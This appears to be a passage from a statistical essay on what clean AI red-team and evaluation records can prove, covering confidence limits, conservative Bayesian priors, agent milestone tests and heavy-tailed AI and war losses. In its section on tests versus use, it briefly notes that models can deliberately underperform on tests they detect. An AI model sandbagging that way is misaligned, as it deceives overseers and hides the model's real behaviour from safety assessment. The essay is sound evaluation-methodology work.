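*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight sets of test prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful output from a model. The figures below are calculated from the number of prompts in three of the sets and are not results for any model.

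| Prompts, all passed | 95% limit on the harm rate | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 100 | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% |
| 2,100 (SafetyBench) | 0.14% | Under one in a billion | 12.2% |

SafetyBench, the largest of the eight benchmarks, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a failure there would be a wrong answer, not a harmful act. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. For a rate of 1 in 100 they need only 299, and seven of the eight benchmarks have at least that many. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to certify safety against common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

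A clean test record can also support a valid limit on the harm rate while barely changing a reader's beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. The chance of seeing no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so a clean run reduces the reader's probability for the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same record would reduce the probability of the higher rate to about 7%. Even one harmful output in the 520 would then favour the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

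Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer trials. Suppose an expert team would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that this is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would give when the candidate failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But someone has to measure the 90% on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. The team's whole campaign also counts as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on the model's previous answers.

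### Hoeffding's inequality

Some tests produce a score instead of a pass or a fail. Hoeffding's inequality covers both. For n independent results between 0 and 1, and any margin t above zero,

P(true mean ≥ observed average + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The proof applies Markov's inequality to an exponential function of the sum of the results.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) use this inequality in a proposed certification scheme for AI regulation. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer then takes a sample of inputs, disturbs each one at random many times, and records how strongly the network favours a wrong answer. The developer fits a normal curve to each input's scores to get the chance of an error on that input, then averages these chances and uses Hoeffding's inequality to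 calculate the average's margin of error.

For 2,100 results that are all zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln 20 / 4,200), or 2.7%. The zero-failure formula gives 0.14%, about a nineteenth of that. Hoeffding's margin is wider because the inequality has to hold for every distribution between 0 and 1, including that of a system that fails half the time, whose results vary the most. The results of a system that fails 1% of the time have only about a twenty-fifth of that variance, but the inequality doesn't use the variance. For n tests with failure probability p, it limits the chance of seeing no failures to e^(−2np²), while the actual chance is about e^(−np). With p = 1% and n = 2,100, the limit is 66% and the actual chance is under one in a billion.

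The number of tests that Hoeffding's inequality requires therefore grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p. Levy and Perl point out that a developer can use the inequality to calculate the sample size in advance, and give the example of certifying a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. This requires about 2.3 billion billion tests, while the zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion tests without a failure. At a million tests a second, the first would take about 73,000 years and the second about 77 minutes.

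Hoeffding's margin also covers only the error from sampling the inputs, not the error from assuming a normal curve. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models often fail the test for normality when the disturbances are typing errors, and that the formal guarantee is then lost. They say the estimates can still be accurate, citing a comparison where the estimated success rate was within 0.17 percentage points of a true rate of about 94%. That error is small relative to 94%, but 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion target.

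### Certifying one failure in a billion

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 billion runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in a billion uses. Methods based on a network's activations can estimate such low rates with far fewer runs, but without a guarantee. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) keep the guarantee and replace most of the runs with proof.

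Suppose a reasoning tool proves that a program behaves correctly on every input outside some region. If a randomly drawn use falls inside the region with probability w, the overall failure probability is w times the failure probability inside the region. Testers can therefore draw all their inputs from the region, and they need only w times as many as they would without the proof. If they would otherwise need 3 billion clean runs, they need 3 million when w is one in a thousand and 3,000 when w is one in a million.

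Ray and Thakkar built a tool, DiSE, that repeatedly chooses between proving and sampling, based on which is likely to reduce the uncertainty more for the effort it takes. In their introductory example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, and only about one input in 176 is that large. DiSE uses a single proof to rule out failures below 50, then samples only the remaining inputs. It found the exact failure rate for 59 of 126 benchmark programs.

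Proving properties of AI models is much harder. DiSE handles deterministic programs that do arithmetic on whole numbers, and Levy and Perl report that exact verification of a neural network becomes infeasible beyond a few thousand neurons. The saving also relies on knowing how often real uses fall in the unproved region, and Ray and Thakkar assume that the distribution of inputs is known exactly. In the example with 3 million runs, the tests only limit the failure probability inside the region to one in a million. If attackers learned to send only inputs from that region, the program could fail at 1,000 times the certified maximum rate.

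Testing a system until no faults remain is not an alternative. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Faults that cause frequent errors tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failures.

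### Agents that need several steps

A dangerous task may require an AI agent to pass several milestones in order. Testers can save time by starting the agent from a prepared state at each milestone. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models this way on a task with four milestones, with ten attempts at each milestone. Neither model succeeded without help. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues calculate what such a record of failures guarantees about an agent that keeps trying.

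The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Suppose we want 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%, and we count each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty clean tests cover 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only 10.

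If the agent passes each milestone with probability 8.8%, it has a 2.5% chance of failing all forty tests, so in the worst case all four probabilities are about 8.8%. The probability of passing all four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. Such a run could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts, and 166 times that probability is just under 1%. An agent that keeps its progress after a failure needs only four successes in any of its attempts. The probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

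Both calculations assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in use than from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier. The tests do not check this assumption. If one hidden factor determines whether the agent can pass all the milestones, the probability that a single run passes them all could be as high as 8.8% under the Fréchet bounds, almost 1,500 times the figure above. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 finding that estimates from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

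### A belief stated at a single point

A confidence limit describes a testing procedure, but someone deciding whether to switch on a system wants the probability that it will fail. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief, which is a distribution over failure probabilities held before the tests. Few experts can supply a whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few features of it and uses the most pessimistic distribution that has those features. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that any prior giving a more pessimistic answer would contradict something the expert had stated.

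The method grew out of a dispute in the early 1990s, when British regulators had to license Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system that was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler backup system. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some of the argument seemed to be that being fairly confident of one in 10,000 allowed experts to treat one in 1,000 as if it were certain. Bishop and colleagues set out to find when that reasoning is justified.

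Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y, and will state nothing else. The probability that the next use fails is the mean of the expert's distribution. To make the mean as large as possible, we put the confident part of the distribution at y and the doubtful part at 1, where the system always fails:

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

This two-valued distribution is extremal, meaning that no distribution that fits the stated belief has a higher mean. If an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, then x is 0.01, y is 0.0001, and the guarantee is 1.01%, about a hundred times the figure the expert was confident in. Nearly all of the 1.01% comes from the 1% doubt, so even 99% confidence that the failure probability is zero would reduce the guarantee only to 1%.

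The informal argument therefore needs much more confidence than its users might expect. An expert who is 99% confident that the probability of failure is at most one in 100,000 still can't guarantee one in 1,000, which would take about 99.9% confidence. Adding a cap helps more than making a stronger claim. If an expert is 99% confident in a bound of one in 10,000 and also certain that the system fails at most 1% of the time, the guarantee improves from 1.01% to 0.02%, because the expert's remaining 1% of belief can't fall on failure probabilities above 1%.

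### What clean tests add to the belief

It seems absurd to worry that software might fail every time, and a single successful test rules it out. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general formula for the worst prior after a given number of successes and failures. For the expert with 99% confidence in one in 10,000, it gives these ceilings:

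| Clean tests | Ceiling on the chance that the next use fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 0.0104% |

After n tests without a failure, the doubt raises the upper bound most when it is placed on a failure probability of around 1/n, which is high enough to matter but low enough that n tests could plausibly have found no failures. The upper bound never falls below 0.01%, however long the tests continue, because the stated belief is consistent with believing that the failure probability is almost exactly 0.01%.

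A system with a low chance of failure on its next use may still be likely to fail over a million uses. An assessor can make a claim about unlimited use by stating a probability that the program has no faults. An assessor who is 90% sure of this can claim at least a 90% chance that the program never fails. Clean tests don't raise this lower bound, because any faults could be too rare for the tests to find. Such a belief might be reasonable for a short program that experts have checked line by line, but it would be hard to defend for a large language model.

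Conservative assumptions can also require many more tests. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 tests without a failure justify a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will all succeed. Salako and Muhammad kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with those three probabilities requires 46,861 tests without a failure, about ten times as many, because the rest of the prior is left unknown. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst one.

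The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to calculate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the prior that minimises confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate. Using one in place of the other always makes the assessment too optimistic.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor makes at most about 1.1 errors in 10 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in some looser limit. The odds must rise from 9:1 to 19:1, so the error-free record must be 2.1 times as likely at the stricter rate as at the looser one. If the looser limit is one error in a billion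 decisions, that takes about 840 million error-free decisions, compared with 3 billion under the rule of three. The stated belief replaces more than two-thirds of the testing, so an error in the 90% figure would matter a great deal.

The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose an assessor reaches 95% confidence in the monitor after about 900 billion clean decisions, and the monitor then misses one danger. If the log records only that a failure occurred, roughly 10 billion further clean decisions restore that confidence. With a more detailed log that shows which kind of failure it was, the assessor may never regain it. The stated belief allows a prior under which a good monitor sometimes intervenes needlessly but never misses a danger, so a single miss proves that the monitor isn't the good one. An assessor who can also rule out error rates below one in a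 million billion for each kind of failure can regain the confidence, but only after about 10 trillion further clean decisions.

Salako and Muhammad (2026) allow some probability that each result depends on the one before. With this doubt about independence, confidence in the monitor first rises as clean results accumulate, then falls, eventually to zero. A system with a high overall failure rate can produce very long runs of successes if its failures come in clusters, for example because driving conditions stay easy for a long time. A good system with independent errors would eventually fail, though rarely. Under the worst prior, clustering is therefore a better explanation than reliability once the clean run is long enough.

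### From tests to use

All these limits apply only to uses drawn in the same way as the tests. Kaur points out that without an assumption connecting tests to use, a clean record puts no limit on failures in use, because they could be concentrated on inputs that the tests almost never include. A simple assumption of this kind is that no type of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests. The failure probability in use is then at most c times the one in the tests. If c is 10, the limit from 2,100 clean tests rises from 0.14% to 1.4%, but no finite c is large enough if some inputs in use never appear in the tests.

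Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other but less than 0.06 against the real requests, which shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. They aren't meant to, and they may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check. Kaur also notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, so a test record with no failures may not show how a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

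Dependence between test prompts also weakens the evidence. Test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the others. If prompts come in families of m and the correlation within a family is ρ, statisticians divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get an effective number. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the dependence directly in formal reports.

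Published results rarely include the data needed for such a correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, stated that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur can put the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, but can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is the rate users would encounter.

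Failures in use can also depend on each other, and a limit on the failure probability doesn't determine how they are grouped. Suppose copies of a model handle a million tasks a day and each task fails with probability 0.14%. Tests of single tasks can't show whether the failures will be scattered or clustered. There could be about 1,400 scattered failures every day, which a company might be able to find and repair. There could also be no failures on most days and a million on about one day in 700, if all the copies share a flaw that the same event triggers.

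Finally, testers can't let a model release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so they count safer events, such as answers to dangerous questions or completed simulated attacks. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these counts, an analyst has to multiply the probability of a failure by the probability that it leads to disaster, which the tests don't measure, and then add the probability of disaster by other routes. If a clean record limits harmful answers to 0.14% of requests and at most one such answer in a million would lead to a catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe by that route is at most 1.4 in a billion per request. At a billion requests a day, this limit still allows more than one expected catastrophe a day. It is useful only if the true chance that a harmful answer leads to a catastrophe is far below one in a million, and more clean tests of the same kind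 wouldn't show whether it is.

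## Records of past losses and heavy tails

Tests can show how often a system fails, and records of real losses also show how much the failures cost. An insurer can calculate the mean and standard deviation of losses from thousands of past car crashes, then use the mean in Markov's inequality or both figures in Cantelli's. The same could be done with AI incidents if the average recorded loss were close to the true mean. But when a few rare losses are enormous, the recorded average can be far too low, with no sign of the error in the record.

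### No record can cap the mean

Suppose an analyst has a record of 1,000 losses, each of exactly 1, and wants an upper limit on the mean loss with 95% confidence. The record might come from a world where every loss is 1, or from one where one loss in 10,000 is 100 million and the rest are 1. In the second case the mean is about 10,000, but about 90% of records of 1,000 losses would contain only 1s, because 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90.

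If the analyst's method gives a limit below 10,000 for a record of 1s, it will be wrong 90% of the time in the second world, so the limit has to be at least 10,000. But the rare loss could also be 100 billion, which would raise the mean to 10 million and leave the typical record unchanged. Any finite limit the method gives will therefore be wrong in some possible world.

Requiring less confidence doesn't help. If one loss in 10 million is 100 billion, the mean is again about 10,000, and 99.99% of records don't include the rare loss. Even a method with only 1% confidence could not safely give a bound below 10,000.

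Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short modern proof that works like the example. Mixing a tiny probability of a huge value into any distribution can move the mean to any chosen number while almost never changing the sample. An interval that contains the true mean 95% of the time for every distribution must therefore also contain any other number 95% of the time, so its expected length is infinite.

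The original theorem also covers an analyst who keeps collecting data until satisfied. Assuming a finite variance doesn't solve the problem, since both worlds in the example have one. Cantelli's inequality needs the variance as well as the mean, and the variance has the same problem. Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* that no sample gives a valid upper limit on the variance without further assumptions.

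### What a record can limit

The record of 1s puts a lower limit on the mean, because losses can't be negative. If the mean is at most m and the losses are independent, then dividing each loss by m and multiplying the 1,000 results together gives a product with a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, this product reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. For a record of 1s the product is (1/m)^1,000, which is 20 or more whenever m is 0.997 or less. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the mean is above 0.997, but has no upper limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) proves that a more powerful version of this test is valid. In that version, the analyst first takes a weighted average of each factor and 1, using whichever weights make the product largest.

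If no loss can exceed a cap B, we can put an upper limit on the mean loss. The shortfall B − X is never negative, so we can find a lower limit on its mean and subtract that from B. With a cap of 100 million, the record of 1s gives an upper limit of about 300,000. No valid method can give a smaller upper limit for this record, because if 0.3% of losses hit the cap, the record would still occur 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of about 3.9 million. With a cap of 8 billion, the best limit rises to about 24 million, so the limit depends almost entirely on the cap.

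Longer records reduce this dependence. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that, as the sample grows, one interval for the mean of a capped quantity becomes as narrow as any valid interval can be. But the interval can be both narrow and correct only if the sample is large enough to include the rare losses.

The chance of exceeding a fixed threshold is much easier to limit than the mean. None of the 1,000 losses reached a million, so by the rule of three, the chance that a loss does so is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence and without assuming a cap on losses. Limiting the mean first gives a weaker result. With a cap of 100 million, the mean is at most 300,000, and Markov's inequality then limits the same chance to 30%, a hundred times the direct limit. Without a cap, this method gives no limit. When individual losses are available, it is therefore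 better to count how many exceed the threshold than to average them and apply an inequality.

Counting has a weakness too, because it treats a loss of 1 million the same as a loss of 100 billion. Once the threshold is above every recorded loss, the limit stays at 0.3% no matter how much higher the threshold goes.

### When the mean or variance is infinite

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks so slowly that rare, huge values dominate the mean or variance, or make them infinite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. With a minimum loss of 1 and an exponent k, the chance of a loss of x or more is 1/x^k, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. The mean is finite only if k is above 1, and the variance only if k is above 2. The table compares three exponents, and its last three columns give the chance of a loss of at least a million.

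| Exponent | Mean | Standard deviation | Markov's ceiling | Cantelli's ceiling | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.7 in a million | 2.2 in a trillion | 1 in a million billion |
| 1.5 | 3 | Infinite | 3 in a million | None | 1 in a billion |
| 0.9 | Infinite | Infinite | None | None | 4 in a million |

With an exponent of 1.5, Markov's ceiling for a loss of a million is valid but 3,000 times too high. Cantelli's inequality doesn't apply because the variance is infinite, but an analyst may not notice, since every finite record has a finite standard deviation. For a typical record of 1,000 losses, the standard deviation would be about 6. With that figure, Cantelli's formula gives a ceiling of about 4 in 100 billion for a loss of a million, less than a twentieth of the true probability. Any finite standard deviation gives a ceiling that is too low if the threshold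 is high enough, because the ceiling falls with the square of the threshold and the true probability falls only with its 1.5th power.

A sample standard deviation that keeps rising as the record grows is one warning sign of infinite variance. With a tail exponent of 1.5, a record ten times as long typically has about twice the sample variance. But this trend can't be detected in a short record, and even when the true variance is finite, the estimate can jump in the same way when the record first includes a large loss.

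With an exponent of 0.9 the mean is infinite, so even Markov's inequality gives no useful bound. A cap on losses makes the mean finite, and some cap must exist because no disaster can kill more than the world population. Cutting the distribution off at 8 billion deaths gives a mean of about 79, while cutting it off at 8 million gives about 35, so the higher cap more than doubles Markov's bound. (Counting larger losses as equal to the cap, instead of ruling them out, gives means of 89 and 40.) The analyst has never seen a loss near either cap, and a record is unlikely to show which one is right, because only about one loss in 1.6 million would exceed 8 million deaths.

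### Chebyshev's inequality for estimated moments

The version of Chebyshev's inequality by Saw and colleagues limits the chance that the next observation lies far from the *sample* mean, measured in *sample* standard deviations. Stellato and colleagues (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, extended it to several quantities at once. For one quantity and N past observations, the chance that the next one is k or more sample standard deviations from the sample mean is at most

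⌊(N + 1)(N² − 1 + Nk²) / (N²k²)⌋ / (N + 1)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With 1,000 observations, this gives 11.2% at three standard deviations, barely above Chebyshev's 11.1%. At 100 standard deviations it gives 0.1%, ten times Chebyshev's figure. At 1,000 standard deviations it still gives 0.1%, whereas Chebyshev's inequality would give one in a million.

The bound stops falling because an enormous loss might come after all the recorded ones. If exactly one of 1,001 losses is enormous and every order is equally likely, the enormous one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of coming last. The first 1,000 would then look harmless and have a small standard deviation, and no calculation from them could rule out a next loss any number of standard deviations away.

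This argument needs no finite mean or variance, so the inequality holds even for a Pareto distribution with exponent 0.9. But it averages over all the records the analyst might have had, so the chance could still exceed 0.1% given the record the analyst actually has. Yearly records are also far too short, since ten yearly totals can't give an upper bound below 1 in 11.

### What is known about AI losses

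Records of AI incidents cover only a few years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. The incident index combines public databases, company disclosures and lawsuits, and the usage index combines message counts, business spending and the volume of text processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year.

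Usage grew about 4.5-fold each year while incidents doubled, so incidents per unit of use fell by more than half each year, or about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the technology is maturing and that users have learned where it works. They say that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions, and that the indices combine very different events. The analysis comes from the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI risks can be insured.

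Yearly losses may have risen even though incidents per use fell. The number of incidents quadrupled over the two years, so the expected yearly loss fell only if the average incident became less than a quarter as costly. The available evidence suggests that incidents became more costly. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for losing contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. By then families had also begun to bring wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

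The largest loss should increase somewhat as a record gets longer, even if nothing about the losses changes, because there are more chances for a large one. With a Pareto exponent of 1.5, four times as many losses typically give a maximum about 2.5 times as large. The largest loss rises far more steeply in these cases, but Trout and colleagues chose the cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate an exponent.

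Three features of the market make AI records less informative than their length suggests:

- **Dependence.** Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause thousands of losses at once. Those losses would count as little more than one independent observation.
- **Change.** The length of tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a one-year record mixes systems whose task lengths differ by a factor of eight.
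- **Missing labels.** More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies that don't mention AI, so many claims may never be recorded as AI losses.

Insurers can deal with part of the problem by capping payments in their contracts. A policy that pays at most $10 million supplies the bound that is missing in Bahadur and Savage's theorem, so the insurer can calculate an upper limit on its mean payment per claim. But the policyholder, the victims or the government must bear any loss above the cap. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for catastrophes above about $50 billion. They also estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion in lost output, so an upper limit on direct damage would not bound the total harm.

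Heavy tails also weaken insurers' main tool, pooling many independent risks. Suppose 100 firms share their losses equally. If each loss is Pareto with an exponent of 1.5, pooling cuts each firm's chance of paying a very large amount to about a tenth. With an exponent of 0.9, pooling raises that chance by nearly 60%. Every firm now pays a share of the largest of the 100 losses, which is usually too large for dividing it by 100 to make up for the extra exposure.

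### A toy model of sudden jumps

With so little data, theory might suggest the shape of the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with one randomly varying parameter. The system causes no loss unless the parameter exceeds a threshold, at which point its safe state disappears and it jumps to a state that causes a loss. Perrier suggests that the parameter might be computing power, how independently the system acts, or the strength of an attack, but leaves the choice open and uses no data.

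The model's tail depends on what happens just past the threshold, and the paper mixes two cases. In the first, the loss grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above. If the loss is 1 divided by the distance past the threshold, for example, it exceeds a million only when the parameter lands less than a millionth past the threshold. The chance of that is roughly proportional to that distance, so the losses have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1 and an infinite mean, even if the parameter is normally distributed.

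In the second case, which matches Perrier's worked example, the loss grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. A loss above 1,000 needs a distance above a million, so the tail is heavy only if the parameter's distribution has a heavy tail. Perrier assumes that it might, because AI developers could expand resources with few constraints, so the heavy tail is an assumption of the model rather than a result. The paper's main theorem, that the chance of a very large loss approaches the chance of crossing the threshold, could hold only if crossing it always led to unlimited losses.

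In both cases, no loss occurs unless the parameter crosses its threshold, so the chance of a loss of any size is at most the chance of a crossing. If the parameter's mean were known to be ten standard deviations below the threshold, Cantelli's inequality would limit that chance to about 1%, however heavy the tail of the losses. This supports Perrier's advice to monitor such parameters, but someone would first have to find one and locate its threshold.

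### Curves fitted to war deaths

Wars have a much longer record than AI incidents, but the extinction risk estimated from it depends heavily on the choice of curve. The 2024 essay *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses the share of the world population killed by conflict in each year from 1400 to 2000. The average is 0.09%, and the worst year is just under 1%. The essay fits 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of the years and, separately, fits Pareto distributions to different portions of the record.

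| Curve and data | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 111 types, worst 10% of years: median | 0 |
| 111 types, worst 10% of years: mean | 0.59% |
| 111 types, worst 10% of years: 95th percentile | About 5% |
| Generalised Pareto, worst 10% of years | 0.035% |
| Pareto, worst 48% of years | About 0.012% |
| Pareto, years with at least 0.1% killed | About 0.001% |
| Pareto, worst 32 years | 9 in a trillion |

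The paper rejects the 5% figure because, at that rate, humanity would have had about a 4 in 100 trillion chance of surviving those 601 years. But the other estimates in the table range from zero to 0.59%, and changing only the number of years used in a Pareto fit changes the estimate by a factor of more than ten million.

The data are also uncertain because old records are incomplete. To compensate, the analysis scales up the recorded deaths using guesses from Peter Brecke, who compiled the data. Brecke put the recorded share of conflict deaths in 1400 at 3–5% and called his estimates "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The adjustment moves the worst years from the two world wars to the early seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

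A distribution-free bound doesn't require choosing a curve. The cap on losses is known here, because a war can't kill more than 100% of the population. If the recorded average of 0.09% were the true mean, Markov's inequality would limit the annual chance of extinction to 0.09%. But 601 years of records may not include the worst losses. The method based on shortfalls allows for this and gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.6% on the mean, so the limit on the annual chance of extinction rises to about 0.6% too. The method assumes the years are independent draws from one distribution, which is doubtful when a single war can last 30 years.

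A clean record is also hard to use as evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to compile a record that included one. The fact that no year came close is better evidence. The worst year killed under 1% of the population, and historians could have survived to record a year that killed 20%.

### The case for fitting a tail

A ceiling of 0.6% a year is compatible with a 45% chance of extinction in a century, and also with no chance at all. Someone who has to choose between precautions will want a more definite estimate. Extreme value theory offers one that is less arbitrary than trying 111 curves. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

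P(X > u + z, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess. A positive shape ξ gives a heavy tail with an exponent of 1/ξ, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a maximum. An analyst can therefore learn about large losses from moderately large ones without knowing the shape of the whole distribution. This is useful for a threshold a little beyond the record, such as the water level that a river exceeds once in 200 years when the records cover 100 years.

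The war essay uses a similar argument to put most weight on the 32 worst years, since the far tail should be more informative about extinction than ordinary years are. The tail falls steeply once deaths exceed about 0.1% of the population, so fits that include milder years overestimate the risk. The essay treats 32 observations as enough for a reliable estimate.

Thirty-two years of data are probably too few to support an extinction probability of 9 in a trillion, which implies an exponent of about 4.4. With 32 independent observations, the exponent's standard error is at least 18%, and lowering the exponent by 18% raises the extinction probability more than 50-fold. Many of the 32 years probably belong to the Thirty Years' War, which leaves far fewer independent observations. The fit also extrapolates a hundredfold, from losses below 1% of the population to 100%. The author acknowledges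 that the tail might flatten beyond the data, but replies that it might equally become steeper, and that a much higher estimate for wars with AI, biological or nuclear weapons would require extraordinary evidence.

That reply works better for wars fought with familiar weapons than for wars fought with new ones. Extreme value theory describes larger outcomes of the *same* process, and an engineered pandemic might have very little in common with the process that caused the deaths of the seventeenth century. The problem is worse for AI, because the recorded losses come from AI systems inventing policies, making false statements and having harmful conversations, while the feared catastrophes involve weapons or a loss of control.

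Insurers have sometimes priced rare disasters well without a long record of them. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers' prices were remarkably accurate by the 1970s despite very limited data. They recommend using technical tests of AI systems alongside loss records, because a new system can be tested before it has caused any losses. Such tests can improve estimates of how often failures occur, but the size of the worst failure still has to be estimated by modelling or expert judgement.

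Suppose AI losses above $10 million eventually become common enough to fit a Pareto tail. One such loss in a million would reach $100 billion if the exponent were 1.5, compared with one in 4,000 if it were 0.9. A few dozen independent losses might be enough to tell the two exponents apart between $10 million and $100 million, but they would not show whether the same exponent holds up to $100 billion, where a different kind of failure might cause most of the losses.
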